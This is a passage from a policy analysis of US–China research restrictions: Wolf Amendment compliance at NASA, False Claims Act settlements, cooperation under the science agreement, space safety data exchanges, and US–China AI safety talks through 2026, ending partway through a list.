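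The committee doesn't give a more exact figure. It also doesn't give the total number of papers that NASA grants supported, so readers can't tell from the study how common the problem is. The committee's notes describe the search inconsistently, so anyone who repeated it might get a different list. One note allows up to 25 authors per paper, while another allows only 10 and gives the period as 2015–2016, which is probably a misprint.

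The search would have missed cooperation that never led to a paper and papers that did not mention NASA. The true number of violations could be higher or lower than the committee's count.

The published examples vary widely in how worrying they look. One is a study of tides in a distant planetary system by astronomers in Wisconsin, Illinois and Beijing. Another, on machine learning for high-frequency trading, acknowledges a NASA grant to the University of Michigan. A 2025 paper on decision-making algorithms is more troubling. Its authors included researchers at the University of Texas and at Beihang University, which has been on the US Entity List since 2001 for its work on rockets and drones. The US Navy and Army also supported the research.

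At least one university, Michigan State, had warned its researchers about the restriction. Its grants office explained the rule in a 2020 newsletter and promised to email the wording to the lead researcher on each NASA application. Even so, in 2025 a Michigan State researcher published a machine-learning paper with researchers at two Chinese universities and acknowledged a NASA grant in it.

### Fewer than 50 certifications

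NASA told the committee that it had made fewer than 50 certifications since the procedure began, or no more than about four a year. The certifications covered conferences, bilateral meetings, and a limited amount of scientific and aeronautical cooperation. The committee finds it hard to reconcile so few certifications with hundreds of joint papers.

The numbers of certifications and papers are not directly comparable, because one certification covers an activity that might lead to five papers or none. NASA also cannot certify a collaboration it does not know about, and universities had assured the agency that their projects involved no Chinese partners. The low number of certifications suggests that many researchers bypassed the procedure, but it does not show that NASA knowingly let them.

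The study also doesn't show how strict the reviewers were. Grassley and Moolenaar had asked how many requests succeeded or failed, but the study gives only the total number of requests. Frequent FBI objections would suggest that the review was catching risky projects, but if nearly every request succeeded, the procedure may have worked mainly by discouraging people from asking.

The committee wants NASA to clearly mark its inquiries to the FBI as Wolf Amendment requests, because the bureau might otherwise delay them or treat them as routine correspondence. If that has happened, some reviews may have been less thorough than the law's supporters assume.

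### From a joint paper to a leak

Joint authorship is only indirect evidence of a violation. The committee argues that when a paper acknowledges NASA funding and has Chinese co-authors, there is a "strong presumption" that the authors did the work under the grant. It adds that if they did the work separately, they should not have credited the grant.

The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that even the committee treats such papers as reasons to investigate, not as proof. The firm also describes two innocent explanations that the study does not examine, though the committee's method could flag a researcher in either case. In the first, a researcher finishes a NASA project in Texas and takes a job in Beijing before the paper comes out. The paper may then list both employers even though no Chinese institution took part in the research. In the second, NASA pays for half of a scientist's time, and the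 scientist spends the other half working with a Chinese laboratory on an unrelated project with separate funding.

Even a proven violation would not mean that China had learned anything sensitive. Anyone can read the finished papers, so any harm would have to come from what the authors told each other while writing them. The committee cites failed experiments, laboratory techniques and early results as examples, and argues that such knowledge is often worth more than the paper itself. This is plausible, since learning which methods fail can save another laboratory months of work.

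However, the committee admits that the benefits to Chinese defense institutions are "diffuse, cumulative, and often difficult to quantify". It demands specific, measurable evidence that the United States gains from cooperation, but does not hold its own claims about harm in these papers to the same standard.

The committee comes closest to tracing a leak in the case of Xiao-Hai Yan, a University of Delaware marine scientist who worked on a NASA grant. Chinese provincial documents name Yan as the scientific lead on a small radar satellite that can observe the sea at night and through clouds. The committee thinks this work overlapped with Yan's research for the US government and asks whether one helped the other. It doesn't show that any result from the NASA project was used in the satellite. Yan described the project as environmental research in Delaware, "entirely unrelated to any Chinese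 universities", according to WHYY's *University of Delaware to pay $716K to settle claims*.

The study's clearest account of lost technology involves a Duke University laboratory funded by the Air Force, not NASA. In 2006 the laboratory built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that could deflect microwaves. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged it to work with a laboratory in China and allegedly passed proprietary research to the Chinese laboratory. By 2018, Chinese state media were reporting mass production of similar materials for stealth equipment. The student's actions remain an allegation, but the case includes an invention, a route to China and a later product. The committee offers no comparable case for the hundreds of NASA papers.

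The Wolf Amendment would have prevented only part of this even if it had covered the Air Force. Without a certification, it would have barred the joint work with the Chinese laboratory. But the student, as a member of an American university, could still have worked in the Duke laboratory.

### What counts as bilateral

Some of the committee's cases are hard to classify because the law does not define "bilaterally". In 2019, for example, researchers at the University of Houston and Xidian University published a paper on radar that acknowledged a NASA grant. The Xidian laboratory develops radar for the Chinese military, and its Chinese name includes the words "national defense", which its English sign omits. The researchers also thanked Japan's space agency for satellite data. Work that includes a third country is generally lawful, but these data seem to have been publicly available, and no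 Japanese scientist was an author. If thanking a third country's agency were enough to make a project multilateral, almost any project could escape the ban.

Another paper had authors at the University of Illinois and the University of Nottingham Ningbo China. The Ningbo campus is a joint venture with a British university but operates in China under Chinese law, so it is unclear whether NASA should treat it as Chinese or as partly British.

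In a third case, two researchers who appear to have worked at Texas A&M also listed positions at Chinese institutions. They apparently did the research in the United States, with no separate partner in China. The committee asks whether their dual positions could make the project bilateral. That is hard to answer without knowing whether they held both jobs at once and whether the Chinese institutions took part in the work.

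The amendment bars work with "China or any Chinese-owned company" and does not mention universities. NASA counts them as part of China, but the law firm Ropes & Gray says the law's wording does not directly support this interpretation. The firm found that NASA added this interpretation to its guidebook for grant applicants only in February 2021, so some of the older papers may be weaker cases than the recent ones. The committee replies that NASA has published guidance on the ban since at least March 2013 and that universities cannot plead ignorance. But the committee also asks NASA to clarify several "gray area scenarios", so the guidance cannot have been as clear as the committee claims.

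These cases also show that the number of countries involved is a poor measure of the danger. The Houston paper involved a military radar laboratory, but adding one Japanese co-author would probably have made it lawful. The paper on distant tides is suspect because none of its authors worked in a third country.

The committee seems to recognize this, since it recommends banning federally funded research with any institution on a US restricted list, whether or not a third country takes part. That ban would catch work with a listed weapons laboratory more reliably than a restriction on "bilateral" work does, but it would not cover institutions that officials had not yet listed.

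### False promises and settlements

NASA relies heavily on universities to enforce the ban. Each grant applicant promises not to work bilaterally with China, even if no money is exchanged. If the promise is false, the government can try to recover the grant and, under the False Claims Act, seek up to three times its losses plus penalties.

In December 2024 the University of Delaware agreed to pay $715,580, without a finding of liability, to settle allegations about a NASA grant issued in June 2020. Prosecutors alleged that the university had failed to disclose Professor Yan's job at a Chinese university, Chinese research grant and participation in a Chinese government program to recruit foreign experts. This caused NASA to violate the Wolf Amendment's ban, they alleged, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *University of Delaware Failed to Disclose Professor’s Foreign Government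 Ties*.

The university told WHYY that it had settled to avoid costly litigation and that it relied partly on researchers to be candid. Yan denied being on the Chinese university's faculty, said the recruitment title was mainly honorary, and claimed to have declined to take part in the program. Yan's links to China were not secret, since the university's own news service had promoted the partnership in 2019, the year before the university received the grant. Its managers may not have connected that publicity with the promises its grants office was making.

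A larger case followed in August 2026, when Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million over grants from NASA and the National Science Foundation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* alleges that the university did not tell the agencies about the Chinese positions and funding of Professor C.K. Shum and members of Shum's laboratory. Shum had reported the positions to the university every year since at least 2014. The university learned in 2019 that Shum had joined a Chinese recruitment program, but it did not tell the agencies until 2023.

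Ohio State denies the allegations. A spokesperson told Higher Ed Dive that the university had voluntarily reported the problem and cooperated with investigators. Three months before the settlement, the House committee criticized a 2022 paper from the same laboratory, but NASA had already known about Shum for about three years, so the committee did not uncover the problem.

Arizona State received the grant behind the 2024 paper on planetary cores and passed part of the money to Stanford. After Grassley and Moolenaar's letter, NASA reviewed the grant and concluded that repeated certifications of "no Chinese collaboration" appeared to be false. It also found that the Stanford professor had not disclosed a position at a research center that belongs to China's main nuclear weapons complex. The committee's study gives only the investigators' account, without a response from either university.

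The case also reflects badly on NASA. The researchers had listed the 2024 paper as a product of the grant in a report to the agency, so NASA had the evidence before the campus publication did. Anyone at NASA who opened the paper could have seen the Chinese co-author's affiliation, but the committee found that the agency's program managers did not systematically check such papers.

The Delaware and Ohio State settlements concern what the universities failed to disclose, and neither includes an allegation that a particular technology reached China. Nondisclosure matters because NASA cannot assess a risk that a university does not report, but the size of a payment does not show how much sensitive knowledge reached China.

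The government can also bring such cases without the Wolf Amendment. Ohio State paid $875,689 in 2022 over grants from the Army, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NASA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio State University Pays Over $875,000 to Resolve Allegations*. The research foundation of the State University of New York paid $313,574 over a scientist's undisclosed Chinese ties, in a case the department brought over grants from NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The amendment does not cover the Army, NSF or NOAA, but all three can require applicants to disclose foreign support. The ban goes further by requiring NASA to refuse or certify a project that another agency could choose to fund after weighing the risk.

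### NASA's new office and the committee's recommendations

The committee found that for years NASA had no mature research security program and did not systematically monitor projects after funding them. NASA has since set up a dedicated office, begun using software to find undisclosed partners, and revised the terms of its grants. The committee calls these changes a model for other agencies. They may well do more to enforce the ban than the original wording did, but it is too early to know whether they have reduced violations.

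Several of the committee's 13 recommendations would make violations easier to find. NASA would require authors to cite their grant numbers and state what each co-author contributed, and it would train program managers to check papers during a project. A joint task force of the Justice Department and NASA's inspector general would investigate suspect papers. NASA could suspend universities for at least a year if they repeatedly broke the rules.

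The committee's main proposal for the rest of the government is the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, rather than copying the Wolf Amendment into every agency's budget. Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced the bill on the day the study came out. It would bar anyone working under a federal research award from doing research with an institution on a US restricted list, or with a person affiliated with such an institution.

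| | Wolf Amendment | SIRA Act, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| US bodies covered | NASA, OSTP and those they fund | Researchers with awards from any federal agency |
| Chinese partners covered | China and any Chinese-owned company | Institutions on US restricted lists and people affiliated with them |
| Work with a third country | Generally allowed | The committee wants it covered |

The bill would therefore affect far more American researchers than the Wolf Amendment does, but fewer Chinese institutions. A NASA-funded astronomer could work with an unlisted Chinese university without breaking the SIRA Act, but would still need a certification under the Wolf Amendment.

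The House Select Committee on China also wants a national center to take over research security from the individual agencies. A fee of 0.1% to 0.4% on research awards, or $1,000 to $4,000 on a $1 million grant, would pay for it. In October the committee was still urging Congress to pass the SIRA Act. In *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), the committee published more than 700 pages of records from investigations at the National Science Foundation. These records describe undisclosed jobs and payments, so they are better evidence for checking disclosures than for a ban.

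Agencies can also restrict collaboration without waiting for the bill. The Pentagon audited research security at major universities and ended more than 80 collaborations, according to an October press release from the House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar* (2026).

### The science agreement's record before 2024

No one has done a comparable search for leaks through the Science and Technology Agreement. The most specific evidence is a count of patents from 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement that China had commercialized without any commercial benefit to the United States.

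This supports the complaint that China gained more from some joint projects, but it is weak evidence that sensitive knowledge leaked. Patents are public, and many useful inventions have no military value. The Congressional Research Service does not break the 400 patents down by field or explain how much American researchers contributed to each. The lack of American profit might be disappointing but fair if a Chinese team made an invention largely by itself during a joint project, but it would be much more serious if the team had patented an American partner's idea.

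The count also doesn't show how many projects went well. By 2017 the agreement had been in force for 38 years and had dozens of agreements under it, so 400 patents could reflect a few badly designed programs or a problem across many fields.

The Clean Energy Research Center, which the two governments set up in 2009, better illustrates the dispute over commercial technology. Its work was part of a wider effort on electric vehicles, energy efficiency, renewable energy and coal. Officials on both sides praised its technical advances, and a former Chinese science minister considered it a model for the agreement. Some American companies and other critics thought it had ignored the danger of sharing basic American intellectual property and had helped Chinese competitors, particularly in electric vehicles.

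Both accounts could be true, since a project can produce good research and still help a competitor. But China's success in electric vehicles has other likely causes, including heavy state support and a very large home market. Critics who blame the center would need to show which American technology Chinese companies obtained there and how they used it, and its supporters would need to show what American companies gained. The Congressional Research Service reports the dispute without settling it.

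The center's aim of bringing new technologies to market was part of the problem, because it gave each side a reason to want the other's most valuable ideas. The 2024 renewal is supposed to avoid this by limiting the agreement to basic research, so it probably would not cover a similar center.

The regular reports that Congress required until 2016 could have helped settle these arguments, because they had to cover technology transfer and compliance with export controls. Congress ended them a year before officials counted the 400 patents. Some lawmakers later complained that they could not tell what the agreement had given China, and the decision to end the reports was part of the reason.

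There seems to be no public evidence yet that the 2024 protections have prevented or allowed a leak. The renewal has led to few known projects, so the new rules on data, scope and disputes have had few projects to apply to. The House Oversight Committee's request to the Government Accountability Office may produce the first proper count of agreements with China. That count would show what agencies had approved, but not what Chinese partners learned.

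### Why the two records are hard to compare

Comparing the hundreds of suspect NASA papers with the 400 patents can't show which rule gave better protection. The papers may have violated a ban, while the patents came from lawful projects whose profits may have gone to the wrong country. Investigators also searched NASA's papers far more closely than anyone has searched the work done under the science agreement, so the agreement could look safer only because people know less about it.

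Nobody has done a proper test, which would follow similar projects under both rules, with similar partners and equally careful checks. The nearest comparison is between NASA and the Department of Energy, which the Wolf Amendment does not cover. The Washington Examiner reports that an earlier study by the Select Committee and the House intelligence committee found roughly 4,350 federally supported papers involving research relationships with Chinese institutions. The letter to NASA describes that study as an investigation of the Energy Department.

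The much smaller number at NASA is what one would expect if the ban discouraged collaboration. But the two agencies fund different amounts and kinds of research, and the committees may have counted the papers differently. The comparison also provides little evidence about the science agreement, because American scientists do not need it to write papers with Chinese colleagues.

Much knowledge moves between the two countries in ways that the records of the Wolf Amendment and the science agreement do not cover. The Congressional Research Service estimates that 124,350 Chinese graduate students were in the United States in 2023, while only 469 Americans were studying in China. It considers study in the United States central to China's scientific progress. The science agreement provided a framework for such study, and the Wolf Amendment does not stop a Chinese student at an American university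 from working on a NASA project. Neither rule governs the commercial services involved in accusations that Chinese firms copied American AI models.

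## What was gained and lost by limiting cooperation

A rule that offers little protection may still be worth keeping if it does little harm. Critics of the Wolf Amendment argue that it did a lot of harm by pushing China into building a rival space program and scaring NASA away from useful contacts, and that it did nothing for human rights. Its defenders doubt that it prevented many good projects.

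### A space station planned since 1992

In Hart and colleagues' published debate, Hart argues that keeping China out of the International Space Station (ISS) strengthened its resolve to build its own station, Tiangong. The order of events seems to fit this view. China expressed interest in the ISS in 2007, Congress passed the ban in 2011, and China launched the first part of its permanent station in 2021. China is also planning a research station on the Moon with its own partner countries, separate from NASA's Artemis program.

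But China had decided to build a station long before. Cheng points out that the station was the third stage of Project 921, the human spaceflight program that Chinese leaders approved in September 1992. That was almost 19 years before the Wolf Amendment and six years before the first piece of the ISS reached orbit. Kevin Pollpeter, who studies China's space program at the research organization CNA, has found that competition with the United States was already a motive in 1992. He said this at a webinar for the law's tenth anniversary, transcribed in Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* (2021).

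Charles Bolden, the former NASA administrator, gave the most useful evidence at the same event. On the October 2010 trip that annoyed Wolf, Bolden's team climbed inside a module for Tiangong-1, the small laboratory that China launched the following year as a step toward the permanent station. Congress had not yet passed the ban, so it cannot explain why China was building the module. Bolden dislikes the law and would have reason to blame it for China's progress, but he said that China was moving at the pace it had set in 2010.

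The legal scholar Hung (2022) reaches much the same conclusion in *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?* Humiliation may have contributed, but China's existing plans set the pace of its station program, which the ban neither started nor stopped.

The law may have had more effect on whether Chinese astronauts visited the ISS. Bolden wanted to let China take part in research there, but not to make it a full partner. NASA gave Chinese engineers its docking standards, hoping their capsule would fit the station. Officials also drafted an agreement based on the one that had brought in Russia. They worked on it until Obama left office, but never asked Congress to allow it.

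Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council's staff under Trump, doubts that the law was the main obstacle. Russia had brought the ISS vehicles and long experience of living in orbit, but Pace thinks China offered nothing in human spaceflight that would justify the political effort. Even if Bolden had succeeded, China would probably have continued with Tiangong, since visiting the ISS would not have given it its own station.

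The 2011 law did not start China's lunar program either, since China sent its first probe to the Moon in 2007. But the law may have influenced China's choice of partners. In 2019, Todd Harrison, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that exclusion might encourage China to build a rival coalition, The Space Review reported. Two years later, China and Russia announced plans for a joint lunar station. Harrison's warning looks reasonable in hindsight, but Russia had its own reasons to look for partners outside the West after it annexed Crimea in 2014.

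The ban did not isolate China, because it did not apply to America's allies. The European Space Agency kept working with Chinese institutions, and the Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti trained with Chinese crews. Bolden said NASA encouraged its partners to work with China.

### No visible effect on human rights

No one in this debate offers evidence that the amendment improved human rights in China. Secure World Foundation's *Engaging with China on Space Activities* finds little sign that it affected Chinese domestic policy. In the decade after 2011, Beijing cracked down on Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang and restricted voting rights in Hong Kong. It seems unlikely that things would have been worse without the law, because Beijing stood to gain little from NASA.

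The law was also poorly designed for this purpose because it does not specify what China would have to do to end the restriction. Even if Beijing had released every political prisoner, NASA would still have needed a certification to plan a joint mission. According to the same briefing, the law also gave Chinese officials a pretext for deflecting criticism of their secrecy.

Pace replies that Wolf thought it was wrong to cooperate with a government that committed such abuses, regardless of the costs and benefits or whether refusing made it behave better. This position is coherent, and it explains why the lack of results has not troubled the law's supporters. It is a more persuasive argument against a joint spaceflight, which would honor both governments, than against a warning that protects an American spacecraft.

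### Contacts that NASA avoided

Hart describes civil space engagement between the two countries as "near-zero". Bolden's account is more positive. After briefing Congress, NASA helped China choose a landing site for a lunar rover, worked with Chinese officials on air traffic management, and studied Himalayan glaciers with Chinese scientists. Bolden thought the law had seriously limited only human spaceflight. The accounts are compatible because Bolden left NASA in 2017 and Hart was writing in 2025. But there were few certifications, which suggests that such work was always rare.

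A chilling effect means that officials avoided contact the law allowed, and a small number of projects does not by itself prove that. The Kepler conference of 2013 is one example of such avoidance, and Jon Lowet of the National Committee on US–China Relations, a nonprofit, described another at the webinar. Also in 2013, he was organizing a forum in Houston for young American and Chinese leaders and spent a couple of months arranging a visit to NASA's Johnson Space Center. About a week before 40 people were due to fly in, NASA canceled the visit out of caution, though the group could still come as ordinary tourists.

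People attending a nonprofit's forum would not normally count as the "official Chinese visitors" whom NASA is not allowed to host. NASA later refused to let a serving astronaut attend the forum in China, although two astronauts had taken part before 2011. Lowet did not know whether NASA refused because of the law or because of worsening relations between the two countries.

An audience member from NASA's Langley Research Center reported being told not even to answer emails from Chinese addresses, and said the law had stopped much Earth science from getting started. Pace thought the instruction might just be good computer security. One comment can't show how common such instructions were, but this one ruled out contact far more limited than a joint program.

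Pace also said there was no "large backlog of wonderful projects" that the amendment had blocked, and that anything worth doing could pass its tests. This is hard to check because scientists who expect a refusal don't write proposals.

The ban seems to have deterred contact unevenly. Many university researchers apparently paid it little attention, judging by the hundreds of suspect papers, while NASA, whose budget depends on Congress, turned away tour groups. If so, the law discouraged some harmless official contact and failed to stop much of the research its supporters worry about most.

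Pollpeter compared NASA with the Defense Department. Congress also restricts the department's exchanges with the Chinese military, but the department has kept up high-level talks, ship visits, disaster relief exercises and meetings about safety at sea. For about a decade, the defense secretary had to certify each year that no one had broken the rules. NASA has to certify each activity in advance, which gives its officials many more occasions to decide that a meeting isn't worth the trouble.

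### Orbit data for Mars

Safety information is the closest parallel in space to a warning about an AI incident. A collision between two spacecraft harms both owners, so each has a reason to tell the other where its spacecraft is going. Operators exchange ephemerides, which are tables of a spacecraft's predicted positions, and compare them to find conjunctions, or close approaches, and decide whether one spacecraft should move.

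China's Tianwen-1 probe, launched in July 2020, entered orbit around Mars on 10 February 2021. NASA already had three working orbiters there. According to Associated Press' *US, China consulted on safety as their crafts headed to Mars* (2021), the Chinese space agency said the two sides held working-level meetings between January and March. Caixin Global's *China and US Exchange Mars Probes Data Despite Frosty Political Relations* (2021) reported that a senior Chinese space official told reporters in March that they had exchanged orbital data. The two sides therefore exchanged data within about three months of starting these meetings.

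NASA used the Wolf Amendment's exception to exchange data with China about their Mars missions. Liu reported in *US China exchange data their Mars missions* that the agency had sought approval from Congress first. The 30-day notice was probably only a small burden, because the probe took almost seven months to reach Mars and NASA knew when it would arrive.

NASA was coordinating with the European, Indian and Emirati space agencies at the same time, according to a NASA statement that Global Times quoted. The contact with China apparently still wasn't multilateral enough to avoid the procedure, because NASA was talking to each of the four agencies separately, although all the talks concerned the same planet.

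A 30-day notice period would be much less suitable for an individual alert. The collision-screening log that NASA JPL (2021) produced on 23 June lists Tianwen-1 with seven other active orbiters. Its most urgent category, red, is for close approaches less than 14 days away. If NASA had to certify each red alert separately, the spacecraft would have passed or collided before the waiting period ended. Certification is useful for collision alerts only if it covers a continuing exchange.

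### Collision warnings near Earth

The US military, which the Wolf Amendment does not cover, has issued most of the American warnings about satellites near Earth. Its early warnings to China were slow even without that restriction. *Renew Space Dialogue with China* (War on the Rocks, 2022) reports that in 2013 American officials had to fax one to a Chinese number and hope that someone would read it. Frank Rose, a State Department official, explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Conflict resolution in space* that even a routine message went from a military operations center through the Pentagon, the State Department and the US embassy in Beijing to a Chinese contact. It then had to pass through the Chinese bureaucracy.

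The main problem was that the two governments had not agreed on whom to contact. The US military could send warnings directly to almost every country except Russia and China. Defense News' *China-US Space Relations See Small But Important Step* (2014) reported that Chinese officials had asked that year for a direct military link. The two sides agreed in 2014 to use email, and set up a direct link in 2015. The email agreement fixed a dangerous practical problem, and it came from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the same forum where John Holdren's talks had broken the spending ban in 2011.

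Having a direct link did not ensure that both sides would use it. The link was about six years old in 2021, when China complained to the United Nations that SpaceX's Starlink satellites had come too close to its space station twice that year. According to The Space Review, the United States replied that neither approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to raise the matter before the complaint.

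Operators can also disagree about how likely a collision is. In April 2021, European observers estimated a one-in-five chance that a dead weather satellite would hit a used rocket stage, while other analysts estimated one in fifty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). An operator who receives a warning therefore needs to know something about the data and method behind it, or may waste fuel on a false alarm.

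The most encouraging exchange took place on 1 October 2025, when the Chinese space agency warned NASA about a possible collision and offered to move its own satellite if NASA's stayed where it was. Agreeing on which satellite will move is important because two satellites that both try to dodge can end up on a new collision course. NASA had sent China such notes for years, but China had never sent one first, NASA's Alvin Drew said in *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*. *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* (Werner, 2025) quotes the message, which was short and practical.

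The legal basis for these notes is unclear. Agreeing on which satellite should move looks like bilateral coordination, which NASA cannot pay for without a certification. NASA may have a standing certification for such notes, or its lawyers may think basic safety messages fall outside the ban. Receiving a warning is easier to defend than sending one, since the law restricts NASA's spending and not what China sends.

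China's motives are also uncertain. Some people at the conference where Drew spoke saw a greater willingness to coordinate, but The Space Review notes that China is launching large groups of satellites and has more to lose from collisions. Self-interest may be enough for a safety channel. Pace recalled that Chinese scientists once agreed to tell NASA before a spacecraft crashed into the Moon, so that an American orbiter could observe the plume. NASA got no warning, apparently because the scientists needed permission from higher up. Only American science stood to gain from that warning, whereas in 2025 a Chinese satellite was at risk.

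Satellite operators can also track the other side's satellites to check whether a warning is plausible. AI testers often can't make a similar check, because a government that hears about a dangerous fault in a foreign AI model may have no access to the model.

### Health research under the science agreement

The benefits of the science agreement are clearest in medicine. In a CSIS analysis, Seligsohn and Kennedy credit cooperation with producing a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, improving seasonal flu vaccines, and helping to keep HIV from spreading widely in China.

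In the birth-defects study, American and Chinese researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies in the 1990s to test whether folic acid, a vitamin, prevents serious defects of the brain and spine. In northern China, where these defects were unusually common, they affected about five in every 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid, and about one in 1,000 among women who took a daily pill from before conception into early pregnancy. Researchers in a country with fewer cases would have needed a larger study to measure the effect as clearly. Earlier trials had pointed to folic acid, so the study deserves only part of the credit for the cases prevented since, but its results were useful far beyond China.

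Influenza surveillance depends more on continuing cooperation. Flu viruses change constantly, so scientists need recent samples from many countries to choose the strains for each year's vaccine. The partnership is therefore valuable but easy to disrupt. By August 2018, American laboratories had waited more than a year for Chinese samples of H7N9, a bird flu virus that had killed hundreds of people in China.

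The science agreement promised only "best efforts" on access, so it could not force China to hand over the samples. Scientists had built a good working relationship over decades, but officials could still block the samples when they became politically sensitive. Access is also a problem outside medicine. Pace complained that China requires permission to use scientific databases that NASA and European agencies would leave open.

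Health agencies on both sides supplied the money and the scientists, so the successes were only partly due to the agreement. The agencies might have done some of this work under separate arrangements, but each would have had to negotiate its own terms on access and ownership.

### The fall in joint papers

Scientists in the two countries also publish fewer papers together than they used to. Simon and Wagner, citing the US National Science Foundation, report that the number of joint papers peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 in 2022, a drop of 18%. Before the peak, the number had grown by at least 10% a year since 2005, and China had become America's most frequent research partner.

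The dates don't fit the idea that the Wolf Amendment caused the fall in joint US–China papers. The amendment was in force for six of the years in which joint papers were increasing, and it covers only a small part of American science. The science agreement was in force during almost all of both the rise and the fall. The two governments did not narrow it until December 2024, too late to affect papers published in 2022.

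Other causes fit better. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many academics, particularly scientists of Chinese origin. The US government also tightened visa controls and background checks, as Responsible Statecraft's *Why can't we just let American & Chinese scientists get along?* describes. Then the pandemic sharply reduced travel and exchanges between the two countries.

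These causes are hard to separate. Research often takes years to reach publication, so many papers from 2018 and 2019 must have come from projects that began before the China Initiative. The pandemic affected every country, but American co-authorship with the European Union still grew by 21% between 2017 and 2024, and co-authorship with India nearly doubled. This points to something specific to relations with China, although China's long border closures could be part of it.

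Simon and Wagner found that joint work declined most steeply in sensitive areas of engineering, while joint work on liver disease and genetic epidemiology grew by more than half over a decade. Supporters of selective limits would want roughly this pattern. It may also mean that scientists in sensitive fields became afraid to do lawful work, but we can't tell that from the number of papers.

Seligsohn and Kennedy cite research showing that the decline has reduced scientific productivity even in fields unrelated to national security. They add that scientists have not made up for lost Chinese partners by working more with people elsewhere. The growth in papers with Europe and India does not necessarily contradict this, because the scientists who gained partners there may not be the ones who lost partners in China.

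## US–China talks on AI and the law that governs them

The US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI while scientists in the two countries were writing fewer papers together. Diplomats and Treasury officials have run these talks, and the Wolf Amendment and the science agreement have played little part in them.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold official talks on AI. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

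The American technical experts raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, mostly diplomats, protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on advanced chips. Nobody at the meeting could settle either complaint, and the two sides had no obligation to meet again. They held no second session before Biden left office in January 2025. Biden and Xi announced their shared position on human control of nuclear weapons at a separate meeting in Peru in November 2024.

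### Beijing, May 2026

The governments tried again under Donald Trump. When he visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, they agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society traced some of the momentum to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its abilities had raised fears of cyberattacks, and Anthropic had released it only to a limited group. Chinese officials at first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting China's access. Later they began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on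 misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. But Beijing also hopes that AI agents will help it leap ahead, so it is likely to speed up their development too.

In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggested that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models. This would go well beyond talking, because the United States would be helping a rival secure its critical infrastructure.

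Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with making the two governments' dialogue on AI more pragmatic, but Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could show Washington where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable. Simon and Wagner make the same argument for joint research. In both cases, each side can learn about the other.

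### The copying accusation

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the next round of talks, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American AI models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to imitate its answers. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters later reported that during talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique.

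The accusation did not stop the talks. Lim and Kok (2026) found in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts still saw room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, though mistrust remained a serious obstacle. The accusation may have more effect on what American testers are willing to show. The records of a thorough test contain thousands of a model's answers to difficult questions, the kind of material a company would collect for distillation. A tester could avoid most of this problem by sharing scores and methods but not the answers.

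### New York and Washington, September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. According to Lim and Kok, the two sides proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent also described an emergency hotline and said the governments hoped to reach a shared understanding of major risks such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The Chinese side described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

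Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* calls this the "next round", which implies that the New York meeting was the first. On 26 September, both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Three days later, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

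These commitments were modest. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the leaders finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

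A more detailed agenda came from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the talks for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in the November AI dialogue"). One person close to the Chinese negotiators said time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The account identified three:

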